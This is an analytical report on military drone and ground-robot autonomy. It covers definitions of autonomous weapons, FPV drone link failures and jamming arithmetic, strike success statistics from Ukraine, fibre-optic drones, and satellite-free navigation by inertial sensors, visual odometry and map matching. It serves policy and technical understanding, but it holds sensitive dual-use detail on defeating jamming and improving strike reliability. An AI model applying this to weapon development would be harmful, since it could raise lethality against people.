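# How mature military autonomy is: remotely piloted and autonomous drones and ground robots, and the reliability gap between them

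## Remote control, automation and autonomy in weapons

Armed drones and ground robots are uncrewed machines that carry weapons or serve as weapons themselves. People steer most of those in use today. In teleoperation, also called remote piloting, a person controls the machine continuously over a radio, cable or satellite link. The typical example in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and often flies it into the target with explosives on board. Ground robots, also called uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), are controlled in the same way but move on wheels or tracks.

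Software now does part of the pilot's job on some of these machines. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though software may do the rest. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human input. Autonomous weapons get most of the public attention, but even the software-assisted kind was rare until recently. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

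### The kill chain

Armed forces call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Writers divide it in different ways, and a fine division helps in judging machines: launch, navigate, detect, identify, decide, approach, strike and assess. Detecting is separate from identifying because a camera may show something warm under a row of trees long before anyone can tell whether it is a tank, a burnt-out tank or a tractor. Deciding whether to strike is another separate step, since an enemy tank may stand beside an occupied house, or the crew may want to keep the drone for something else.

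After the crew launches an ordinary FPV drone, the pilot uses its video to fly to the area, spot a vehicle, identify it, decide to attack and dive. Each of the pilot's steps needs a working link. Jamming, which is radio noise that drowns out the control or video signal, can therefore end the attack at any point, including the last few seconds.

Terminal guidance covers those last seconds. The pilot still finds the target and marks it on the screen, but software then tracks it and steers toward it, with or without a signal. A weapon that picks its own target doesn't need a pilot to mark one. People choose only where and when to send it and what kinds of object it may attack.

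| Step | Piloted FPV drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Weapon that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Navigate | Pilot | Pilot; on some models, software | Software |
| Detect | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software prompts | Software |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Decide | Pilot | Pilot, by marking the target | Software, within limits that people set before launch |
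| Approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Assess | Crew, often through a second drone | Crew, often through a second drone | People, if another sensor has a view |

Real machines combine features from these columns. The difference between the last two columns is still important, and public debate often obscures it by calling both "AI". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat last-mile targeting separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not necessarily apply to another.

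### Autonomy belongs to functions

Ukrainian industry builds autonomy one function at a time. CSIS describes companies that sell navigation, target recognition or the final approach as separate modules, which fit small FPV drones, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground robots. A plain remote-controlled drone can thus gain terminal guidance without a change of airframe. Whether a drone counts as autonomous therefore depends on which function is meant.

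A machine can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another, so the literature's usual description of autonomy as a single spectrum is slightly misleading. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes autonomy this way when it states that it is not a binary characteristic. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether it selects its own target, regardless of how long or far it flies or how difficult the navigation is. A long-range drone might fly itself for six hours, with no pilot and no satellite signal, to a fuel depot whose position a planner entered before take-off. It is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. A small drone that flies for ninety seconds and then picks one of three trucks by itself is an autonomous weapon.

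An attack without infantry can still be remotely controlled. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated the robots by remote control. Conversely, the National Defense University's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* warns that the label "remotely operated" can lead people to underestimate a system that has target-selection functions.

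### The US definitions

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. After that deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still used the 2023 text and listed revision among the remedies under debate.

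Under the same directive, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator must still decide which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon instructed to attack any T-72 it finds in an area counts as autonomous.

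In practice, that line can blur during a single flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear from the text whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the article suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original order.

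Some homing munitions are similarly hard to classify. A "lock-on-after-launch" missile turns on its seeker only in flight and attacks what the seeker finds. The Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it turns on. The classification therefore depends on what the crew knows and how well it times the launch. If the crew fires on outdated information, the same missile could physically do exactly what an autonomous weapon does.

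### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) matches these terms to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively. Under the directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons because they too can attack without further human input.

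If the operator hesitates, looks away or loses the signal, a weapon with a human on the loop still attacks, whereas one with a human in the loop does not. Jamming the link therefore leaves the operator unable to stop an on-the-loop weapon, which will attack unless its designers made it break off when the link fails.

People use terms such as "in the loop" loosely. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces envision a "human-in-the-loop" role that allows operators to override autonomous weapons when necessary. Most writers would call that "on the loop", although the same study finds that people still made the decisions to attack. American officials often refer to a rule that a human must be in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US directive on autonomous weapons contains no such rule. It instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise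 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act. That fairly describes use in the field, but the Department of Defense applies a stricter standard for approval. If a weapon has any mode in which its makers intend it to function autonomously, it does not qualify for the lighter treatment given to semi-autonomous systems.

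### No agreed definition

Hepworth and colleagues find no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reach much the same conclusion and sort the candidate definitions into two families. Under the "standard" view, which the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human input, so even a purely mechanical device can qualify. "Demanding" views add further requirements. Britain's defence ministry, for instance, once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

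Lundgren and Wood find the standard view too broad for most purposes, since it could include a chatbot that selects people online and sends them propaganda. They object to the demanding definitions because these exclude weapons that plainly belong in the debate, or require features that would make any such weapon illegal from the start. They also report that the Geneva expert group on the subject agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that is close to the American one. A newer proposal, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, presents the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile delivers the explosion.

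Whether military autonomy counts as mature depends partly on how autonomy is defined. CSIS, using evidence up to about the end of 2024, found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. It defined autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. By the standard view, armies have had autonomous weapons for decades.

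### Phalanx and Harpy

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that the US Navy began to install on its ships around 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches the sky, tracks what it finds, works out from speed and course whether the object threatens the ship, and fires if it does. The crew can switch it off, but a missile may leave them only seconds, which is too little time to approve each burst. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, attacks radars by detecting their transmissions and diving on the source. Just Security calls the Harpy arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition, and Lundgren and Wood put radar-hunting missiles and missile interceptors in the same class, along with landmines.

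These weapons could work without modern AI because their targets are so distinctive. Few things other than a missile fly at a warship at great speed, and few things other than a radar emit radar pulses. Open sea and sky also contain little clutter, and a ship's crew usually has some idea which friendly aircraft are nearby. A truck under a camouflage net in a village, with civilian trucks on the same road, has neither a distinctive signature nor clear surroundings. Even Harpy cannot detect from a radar's signal who is standing next to the radar.

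The Department of Defense exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The weapons must protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, and they must select materiel targets, not people.

### Whether it can, and how often it does

The definitions above address only whether a machine can do a task, not how often it does the task correctly. A single good video may show that a machine can do something, but measuring its reliability requires a count of attempts, including the failures that nobody posted online. Lundgren and Wood point out that if autonomy is strictly defined as being able to select targets, a weapon stops being autonomous when it malfunctions. They add "if properly functioning" to their own definition, which keeps such a weapon in the category but doesn't indicate how often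 it functions properly.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. Ukrainian forces also expected hits within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target. An improvement of roughly that size is plausible, but the exact percentages are much less certain than they look.

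A drone's reported success rate can depend as much on which attempts are counted as on the technology. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 on the way to jamming, weather and faults, and hits the target with 40 of the rest. The terminal guidance worked in 80 percent of the approaches, but the mission reliability, the share of attempts in which the machine completes its task under stated conditions, was 40 percent. Both figures are correct, though a salesman will tend to quote the higher one and a company commander the lower.

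Small failure rates also compound over a long chain. If each of the eight steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). At 99 percent per step, the figure is 92 percent. A person in the chain can sometimes recover from a bad step, for instance by flying round again after a poor approach, so automating one more function may remove both a source of error and a means of correcting it. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so earlier test results may not apply to an updated version of the software.

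A hit rate can also hide the worst kind of error, because a drone that accurately strikes a school bus has still hit what it aimed at. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. A weapon that never attacked would have no unintended engagements, but the department specifies in its glossary that reducing them to acceptable levels does not mean never engaging targets. Judging a weapon that selects its own targets therefore requires at least two rates: the share of intended targets it attacks, and the share of its attacks that fall on something else.

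## How remotely piloted machines work and where the link fails

Two radio links connect an FPV drone to its pilot. One carries the pilot's stick movements to the drone, and the other carries the camera picture to the pilot's goggles. An attack needs both, because the pilot cannot aim without video or steer without the control signal.

### One attack, from launch to impact

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes such attacks in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. He spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its sorties. When a request came in, the team prepared a drone, and about a quarter of the drones proved faulty at this stage and could not fly. In the busiest sectors up to a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, so a crew might wait half an hour for a free one. The drones had no compass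 or satellite navigation, so the pilot steered by knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually also had video from reconnaissance drones. In the best conditions the drone struck about 15 minutes after the request.

The video in an FPV drone pilot's goggles is always slightly delayed. Radio waves cross 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second, so almost all of the delay comes from the electronics that process and display the video. If the video is a quarter of a second late, a drone flying at 60 km/h is about 4 metres ahead of where the pilot sees it. That hardly matters over open fields but matters a lot in front of a doorway. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, lists the need for very low delay among the main limits of FPV drones. Pilots must also stay in one place while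 they fly.

The link is weakest when the drone descends to attack. Hills, buildings and trees block or badly weaken these radio signals, and the pilot may be 10 km away with an antenna only a few metres above the ground. A drone diving at a truck parked behind a row of 20-metre trees loses line of sight to the antenna at roughly treetop height, about a second before impact. Jajcay reports that pilots sometimes worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way. This may work against a truck, but it loses much of the precision needed to hit a window or a cellar entrance. Pilots could not reach some targets behind hills at all.

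A second drone can restore the view by hovering between the pilot and the attack drone, high enough to be in sight of both, and relaying the signals. In C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025), a trainer from Typhoon, the drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, describes a more ambitious version, in which a fixed-wing aircraft carries the FPV drone for 30 to 50 km, releases it and then serves as its relay. Either way, the second aircraft has to stay in the air, and if it goes down, the attack usually fails.

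### Why the jammer has the advantage near the target

Whether jamming succeeds depends on how strong the jammer's signal is at the drone's receiver compared with the pilot's. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. The ratio of jamming to control signal at the drone is therefore

J/C = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

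If a pilot and a jammer transmit at equal power, their signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway between them. When the drone is 1 km from the jammer on an flight of about 8 km, the jammer's signal is about 50 times stronger than the pilot's. At 200 metres from the jammer and 8 km from the pilot, the distance ratio is 40, so the jammer's signal is 40² = 1,600 times stronger. Most of the jammer's advantage therefore builds up near the end of the flight, and at 60 km/h the last 200 metres take 12 seconds. Vehicles and infantry often carry small jammers, which puts the jammer where the drone is going.

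Real conditions can raise or lower the jammer's advantage. Trees and buildings weaken the distant pilot's signal, whereas a jammer on the target has a clear line of sight to the drone diving at it. A relay 1 km from the drone would cut the jammer's advantage from 1,600 to 25, if it radiates as much power as the pilot's transmitter did. Frequency hopping, in which the link jumps rapidly between channels, also helps. A jammer that has to cover 100 channels at once can put only a hundredth of its power on each, which reduces its advantage from 1,600 to 16. How much jamming a link survives also depends on the quality of the receiver and the antennas.

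Distance gives a jammer at the target no particular advantage against the video link, because the receiver is with the pilot, about as far from the jammer as from the drone. The jammer may still overpower the signal, since a small drone's transmitter is weak. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency can also watch analogue video and see what the drone is about to attack. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, traces a gradual move to digital video with frequency hopping. Ukrainian and Russian crews also spread out from two main control bands in 2023 to a much wider range of frequencies, and jammers along the front do not cover all of it.

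Jammers don't run all the time. According to the trainer in C4ISRNET, both sides often lack the power and people to operate them, and they tend to find out who is flying before switching them on. A skilled pilot may hit the target with the first drone before the jamming starts, but a second attempt is much harder. Jamming also hampers the side that does it. Jajcay recalls that his side's jammers sometimes grounded the team for hours.

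### How often piloted drones hit

Jajcay counted a sortie as a success if the drone hit its intended target and exploded. His figures for one team over six months break down as follows.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead failed | about 10% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Lost to the team's own side's jamming | about 3% |
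| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else, such as pilot error and dead batteries | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder, since he gives no separate figures for pilot error, batteries that died in flight or signals lost behind terrain. He says even experienced pilots routinely missed or flew into trees and power lines. Jamming and interference account for about 37 of the 57 failures in every hundred sorties. Roughly two in three of the sorties they did not stop succeeded (43 out of 63), which is a fair guess at what this team could have achieved with a link that nobody could jam. Commanders contributed to the 31 percent by at times insisting on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly on.

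Weather and mechanical faults hardly appear in the table because they mostly stopped missions before take-off. Wind, rain, snow or fog could ground the drones, and few had night cameras, in a country where winter darkness lasts 14 hours. Including the missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical trouble or interference lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. The targets were also fairly easy, since most had already been hit by a mortar or a drone-dropped munition. Fewer than one sortie in ten delivered a precise strike that no other available weapon could have made.

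One team in one sector is a small sample, but other estimates are similar. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts typical effectiveness in Ukrainian sources at 20 to 50 percent. It notes large differences between units and sectors and calls the data fragmentary. The Typhoon trainer, speaking to C4ISRNET in November 2025, gave rates of about 70 to 80 percent for the best pilots, 40 to 50 percent for middling ones and as little as 20 percent for beginners. These figures are impressions, not counts, but a fourfold spread between pilots with similar equipment suggests that skill matters about as much as the radio does, and any average depends heavily on who was flying.

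Official totals are far larger but are a poor measure of reliability. *Ukraine's drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate drone branch of its military, claimed 168,000 targets hit in more than 832,000 sorties over seven months. That is about one target per five sorties, but the sorties very probably include reconnaissance flights not meant to hit anything. For January 2026, the same branch reported 140,677 sorties, 37,054 FPV drones expended and an average of 896 targets hit a day, according to Euromaidan Press. Dividing the month's targets by all sorties gives 20 percent. Dividing them by FPV drones expended gives 75 percent, but bomber drones made some of the hits, so the true FPV rate could be almost anywhere below that.

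Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) likewise gives the number of verified strikes since the start of the year but not the number of launches. Units earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a much stronger reason to document hits than misses.

A hit may also fail to destroy the target. Watling found that suitably modified armoured vehicles can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and remain repairable. Ukrainian analysts told him that drone strikes had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as publicly claimed, because crews recovered and repaired many damaged guns.

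Crews compensate by launching several drones at one target. At a 43 percent success rate, three drones would hit at least once about four times in five if their failures were independent. But the failures are usually linked, since the jammer that stopped the first drone is likely to be running when the second arrives.

### Fibre-optic cable

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre behind it as it flies, which carries both the control signal and the video. There is no radio link to jam or detect. The drone can fly behind a hill, into a building or into a basement without losing the picture. It can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

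Molloy dates the first public report of a Russian fibre-optic drone to March 2024. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) places their first large-scale use in August 2024, in the fighting in Russia's Kursk region. Typical ranges had reached 15 to 25 km by January 2026, and some crews have since flown 40 to 50 km.

The secure fibre link has other drawbacks. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or battery. The fibre has no protective sheath, and a kink or uneven winding can ruin it. One crew commander said his unit's vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that proved defective. In mid-2025, Jajcay put the price of a drone with 10 km of cable at about twice that of a radio model. The pilot cannot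 circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly to protect the cable that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.

The Typhoon trainer therefore puts the success rate of fibre-optic drones at 40 to 50 percent at best, well below his figure for the best radio pilots. Shellfire, wind, power lines, road traffic and other Ukrainian drones can all cut the cable. Ukrainska Pravda is more optimistic, writing that these drones can reach a target with "near certainty" without losing the connection. The most likely explanation is that the newspaper means flights with an intact cable under heavy jamming, whereas the trainer means all missions. Where jammers are on, a 40 percent chance is attractive because a radio drone's chance may be close to zero.

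Adoption of fibre-optic drones has been fast, though the published shares cover different forces and months. A Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that they made up no more than 15 percent of drones along the front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they were 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator puts the Russian share in his area at 90 percent. Procurement figures at least confirm the upward trend. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports almost as many in the first four months of 2026.

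### Satellite and mobile-phone links

Pilots can control larger drones through a satellite link, which needs a clear view of the sky instead of a clear line to the pilot. Hills and distance therefore don't break it the way they break a direct radio link. Some of Ukraine's larger drones usually communicate through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to *Fighting for Survival*, a blog post by the analyst Vernon. Ground robots use satellite links too. The terminals are too heavy and expensive for an FPV drone whose whole sortie costs about $500.

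According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, a single company supplies most of the service and can restrict it by location, a practice known as geofencing. Opponents also jam satellite links. The study concludes that forces should combine several kinds of connection and expect all of them to degrade. Some drones now carry ordinary Ukrainian SIM cards and receive corrections over the mobile-phone network, but only where there is coverage.

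### Too few pilots, and pilots as targets

All of these links still need a trained operator. The Typhoon trainer told C4ISRNET that a newcomer needs at least three months to reach beginner level, and that his unit was short of pilots, especially motivated ones. Ukraine's standard course lasts about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped it and learned on the job. By Molloy's figures, Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month on average in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces want to grow from 2.2 to 5 percent of all military personnel to cover the whole front.

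Armies hope that software will relieve this shortage. A Russian industry source claimed in August 2025 that AI would cut operator training by one to two months, according to the Institute for the Study of War. No published trial supports this sales claim. Still, if a beginner succeeds 20 percent of the time and an expert 75 percent, software that takes over the hardest part of the flight could help an army more than a better drone would.

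Pilots are also valuable targets because a trained crew takes longer to replace than a drone. They are easier to find because they stay in one place while flying and their antennas give off signals. Russia's Rubicon units specialise in hunting Ukrainian drone operators and jamming equipment, according to Forces News' *Ukraine can't concentrate forces due Russia's developed precision warfare strategy*. Ukraine also targets Russian pilots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drones hit 105,200 Russian targets in February* lists 4,200 pilot positions struck that month, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the May figure at about 10,000, according to The Odessa Journal (2026). Both are Ukrainian figures and count positions struck, not pilots killed.

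Fibre-optic cable gives pilots limited protection, since Watling found that opponents also locate and strike those who use it. Attacks on pilots have pushed crews further back, and most FPV kills now fall within 3 km of the forward Ukrainian positions. Moving back also makes radio links easier to jam. If the pilot in the earlier example retreats from 8 km to 16 km, the jammer's advantage grows from 1,600 to 6,400.

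Terminal guidance addresses jamming, and Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that it has largely solved the problem Jajcay described. That may be true of losses to jamming, but the software doesn't help with failed warheads, dead batteries, fog or the quarter of drones that never took off.

### What pilots still do better

In the summer of 2025, a competent pilot with a good picture still guided a drone better than automated terminal guidance did. Ukrainian operators gave Watling discouraging reports on "pixel lock", a form of terminal guidance that follows a patch of the image. One experienced officer said his pilots would never use it while they still had video, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The exceptions were air-defence systems, other drones and jammer antennas, which have regular outlines.

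Pilots can keep track of a vehicle half hidden under a net as its appearance changes on approach, because they know what vehicles look like. They can also pick a weak spot, such as an open hatch, and change plan if it turns out to be shut. With a fibre-optic drone, they can search a building room by room, through unmapped corridors and stairwells. Much of their skill lies in preventing problems, by choosing a route that keeps the cable off power lines or by repairing a faulty drone in a dugout.

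Those interviews predate the wide use of newer guidance software in 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed. The officer's preference also applied only when the video feed was working. When jamming or a row of trees cuts off the video, a pilot without the software can only point the drone at the target and hope that momentum carries it there.

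## Flying to the target area without satellites or a pilot

An FPV pilot with working video finds the way by recognising roads, tree lines and villages. A drone that flies beyond its radio link has nobody to do this and usually relies on satellite navigation, such as GPS. The satellites' signals are extremely weak when they reach the receiver, so even a modest jammer can drown them out over a wide area. An opponent can also "spoof" them by sending false signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), most commercial small drones either navigate by GPS alone or lack sensors good enough to keep them flying for long without it.

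Designers replace satellite navigation with a mix of inertial sensors, cameras that track the ground, and stored maps. The inertial sensors and cameras measure how far the drone has moved since its last known position, while matching the drone's surroundings to a stored map gives its current position.

### Why inertial sensing drifts

Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. This method uses no outside signal that could be jammed, but the software also adds up every sensor error twice. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a speed error of *bt* after time *t*, and a position error of ½*bt*². The table uses an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity.

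| Time since last known position | Speed error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 1 minute | 0.6 m/s | 18 m |
| 5 minutes | 3 m/s | 450 m |
| 10 minutes | 6 m/s | 1.8 km |

An error this small can come from a slight error in the software's estimate of which way is down. If that estimate is off by 0.06 degrees, the software counts 0.01 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration. A drifting gyroscope makes the tilt error grow steadily, so the position error grows with the cube of time. A drift of one degree an hour puts the drone about 1.7 km out after ten minutes. Better sensors drift far less, but they cost too much for a drone that flies once. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), another survey, rates inertial sensors alone as reliable for short flights but not long ones.

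### Tracking the ground from frame to frame

A camera can measure motion more directly. Software picks out distinctive points in one video frame, such as the corner of a roof, and finds them again in the next. It calculates how the drone has moved from the points' shift across the image and the drone's height. It needs the height because the same shift in pixels means twice the distance at twice the height. Engineers call this visual odometry, or visual-inertial odometry when they combine it with inertial sensors. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a review of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes the combined version as "essentially ubiquitous" on drones.

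Visual odometry drifts more slowly than inertial sensing, but its error still grows because nothing corrects the small mistake in each step. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek et al., 2025) measured this drift at a German government competition on an airbase in Bavaria. Drones had to fly a 9 km course below 25 metres, over buildings, woods and fields, without satellite navigation. On one forest flight of 1,256 metres, the typical odometry error was 53 metres, or about 4 percent of the distance. At the same rate, the error over 100 km would be about 4 km.

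Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and the biggest obstacle was getting reliable odometry. Motor vibration spoiled the winning team's measurements when the damping on its sensor mount failed. The team's compass, meant to keep the heading straight, was sometimes wrong by up to 30 degrees.

### How a map match resets the error

In map matching, the drone carries images of the ground along its route, usually taken by satellite, and its software looks for the place that best fits the camera's view. A good match gives the drone's position to within a few metres, however long it has been flying. Drift then builds up again until the next match.

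After ten minutes with the sensor in the table, the drone's position is off by 1.8 km and its speed by 6 m/s. A single match corrects the position but not the speed, so the drone would be almost 380 metres off again within a minute. Software therefore compares several matches with the predicted motion between them to work out the speed error and, eventually, estimate the sensor's own bias.

Werner and colleagues won the competition by matching heights instead of photographs. Their drone measured trees and buildings with a laser scanner and compared the result with a public height map. These are their six competition flights, with typical (root-mean-square) errors.

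| Terrain | Distance flown | Error, odometry and compass | Error with map correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

The team had to reconstruct the true positions from landmarks, to within about 5 metres, so the small increases in the last two rows mean little. The correction helped most where odometry errors were large. In an earlier test, the team deliberately set the drone's starting position 32 metres off, and the error fell to about 4 metres once trees came into view. The longest flight covered only 1.4 km of the 9 km required. Three of the six flights ended with a low battery and two with a software or hardware fault.

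Ordinary satellite images can give even better results in good conditions. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) tested its method on 55 km of drone video from 20 flights in Austin, Texas. The mean error was 5.9 metres, and 95 percent of errors were below 11.3 metres. Standard visual odometry on the same flights stayed within 50 metres of the true position only 46 percent of the time.

Those figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The researchers processed the video after the flights, supplied the starting position, and simulated the motion data by adding noise to satellite-navigation records. Their most accurate matching program needed more memory than was available on the small onboard computer they tried. A lighter program fit, but it passed a geometric check on 92.5 percent of frames, compared with 99.2 percent for the most accurate one.

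### Where matching fails

Map matching needs a view that is distinctive and still resembles the map. Open water has hardly any fixed features, and *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found larger heading errors along the central river of one test city. Large fields have the same problem, and over open ground the winning drone in Bavaria relied mostly on odometry instead. Snow makes the ground look different from the stored image by covering field edges and tracks.

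Flying low also makes it harder to match a drone's camera images to satellite photographs. Teams in Bavaria that tried this found it highly unreliable below 25 metres, because a low camera captures walls and the sides of trees, while satellite photographs show roofs and treetops. This is a problem for small attack drones, which often fly low to avoid detection.

At night, a thermal camera can replace an ordinary one. In *Lights Out* (2026), errors on night flights were mostly within a few metres and failures were confined to particular scenes, but the researchers had mapped the sites with precise satellite positioning. *ScalLoc* (2026), which matches thermal video to ordinary satellite maps, is probably closer to what an army could do over enemy territory. Its errors in the countryside at night were typically moderate but occasionally very large, probably because there are fewer buildings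 and less contrast in temperature.

Stored map images also become outdated after construction, floods or tree felling, and shelling can make them outdated within days. A village that has lost its roofs, or a field full of new craters, may no longer match a photograph taken the previous summer. Solving this requires someone to collect new images.

A wrong match is worse than none, because it moves a roughly correct estimate to a wrong place. In *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026), existing matching programs often picked plausible but wrong places when images were over-exposed or showed fog or snow. *SASGeo* (2026) therefore argues that a navigation system should be able to withhold a doubtful position fix. Deng and Sentis do this by rejecting any match too far from where the motion data put the drone. This works well after a short gap between fixes, but after a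 long one the drone could be almost anywhere within a wide area, so the software has to accept a wider range of matches when a false one would do the most harm.

### The V-BAT and D4 trial

Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, published in October 2025, describes a public trial in western Ukraine that paired two drones and included both a failure and a recovery. The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, costs about a million dollars. The D4 is a cheap strike drone that Shield AI developed with the Ukrainian company Iron Belly. Militarnyi's *Shield AI Together With Ukrainian Iron Belly Created Attack Drone* gives the D4's range as 100 km.

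The V-BAT photographed a parked civilian car and the route to it. The operators passed these images to the D4, which set off to follow them using its own camera. Light rain then blurred the lens, and the D4 wandered off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself, reached the car and made several low passes over it.

The recovery is impressive, since a drone relying on inertial sensors alone would probably have ended up kilometres away. Still, at an assumed 100 km/h, the drone would have flown an extra 33 km in those twenty minutes, a third of its stated range, and over enemy territory air defences would have had that much longer to find it. We also can't tell from one flight how often such a recovery happens. Using the V-BAT's photographs avoids the problem of outdated maps, but it requires sending an expensive aircraft over the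 route first.

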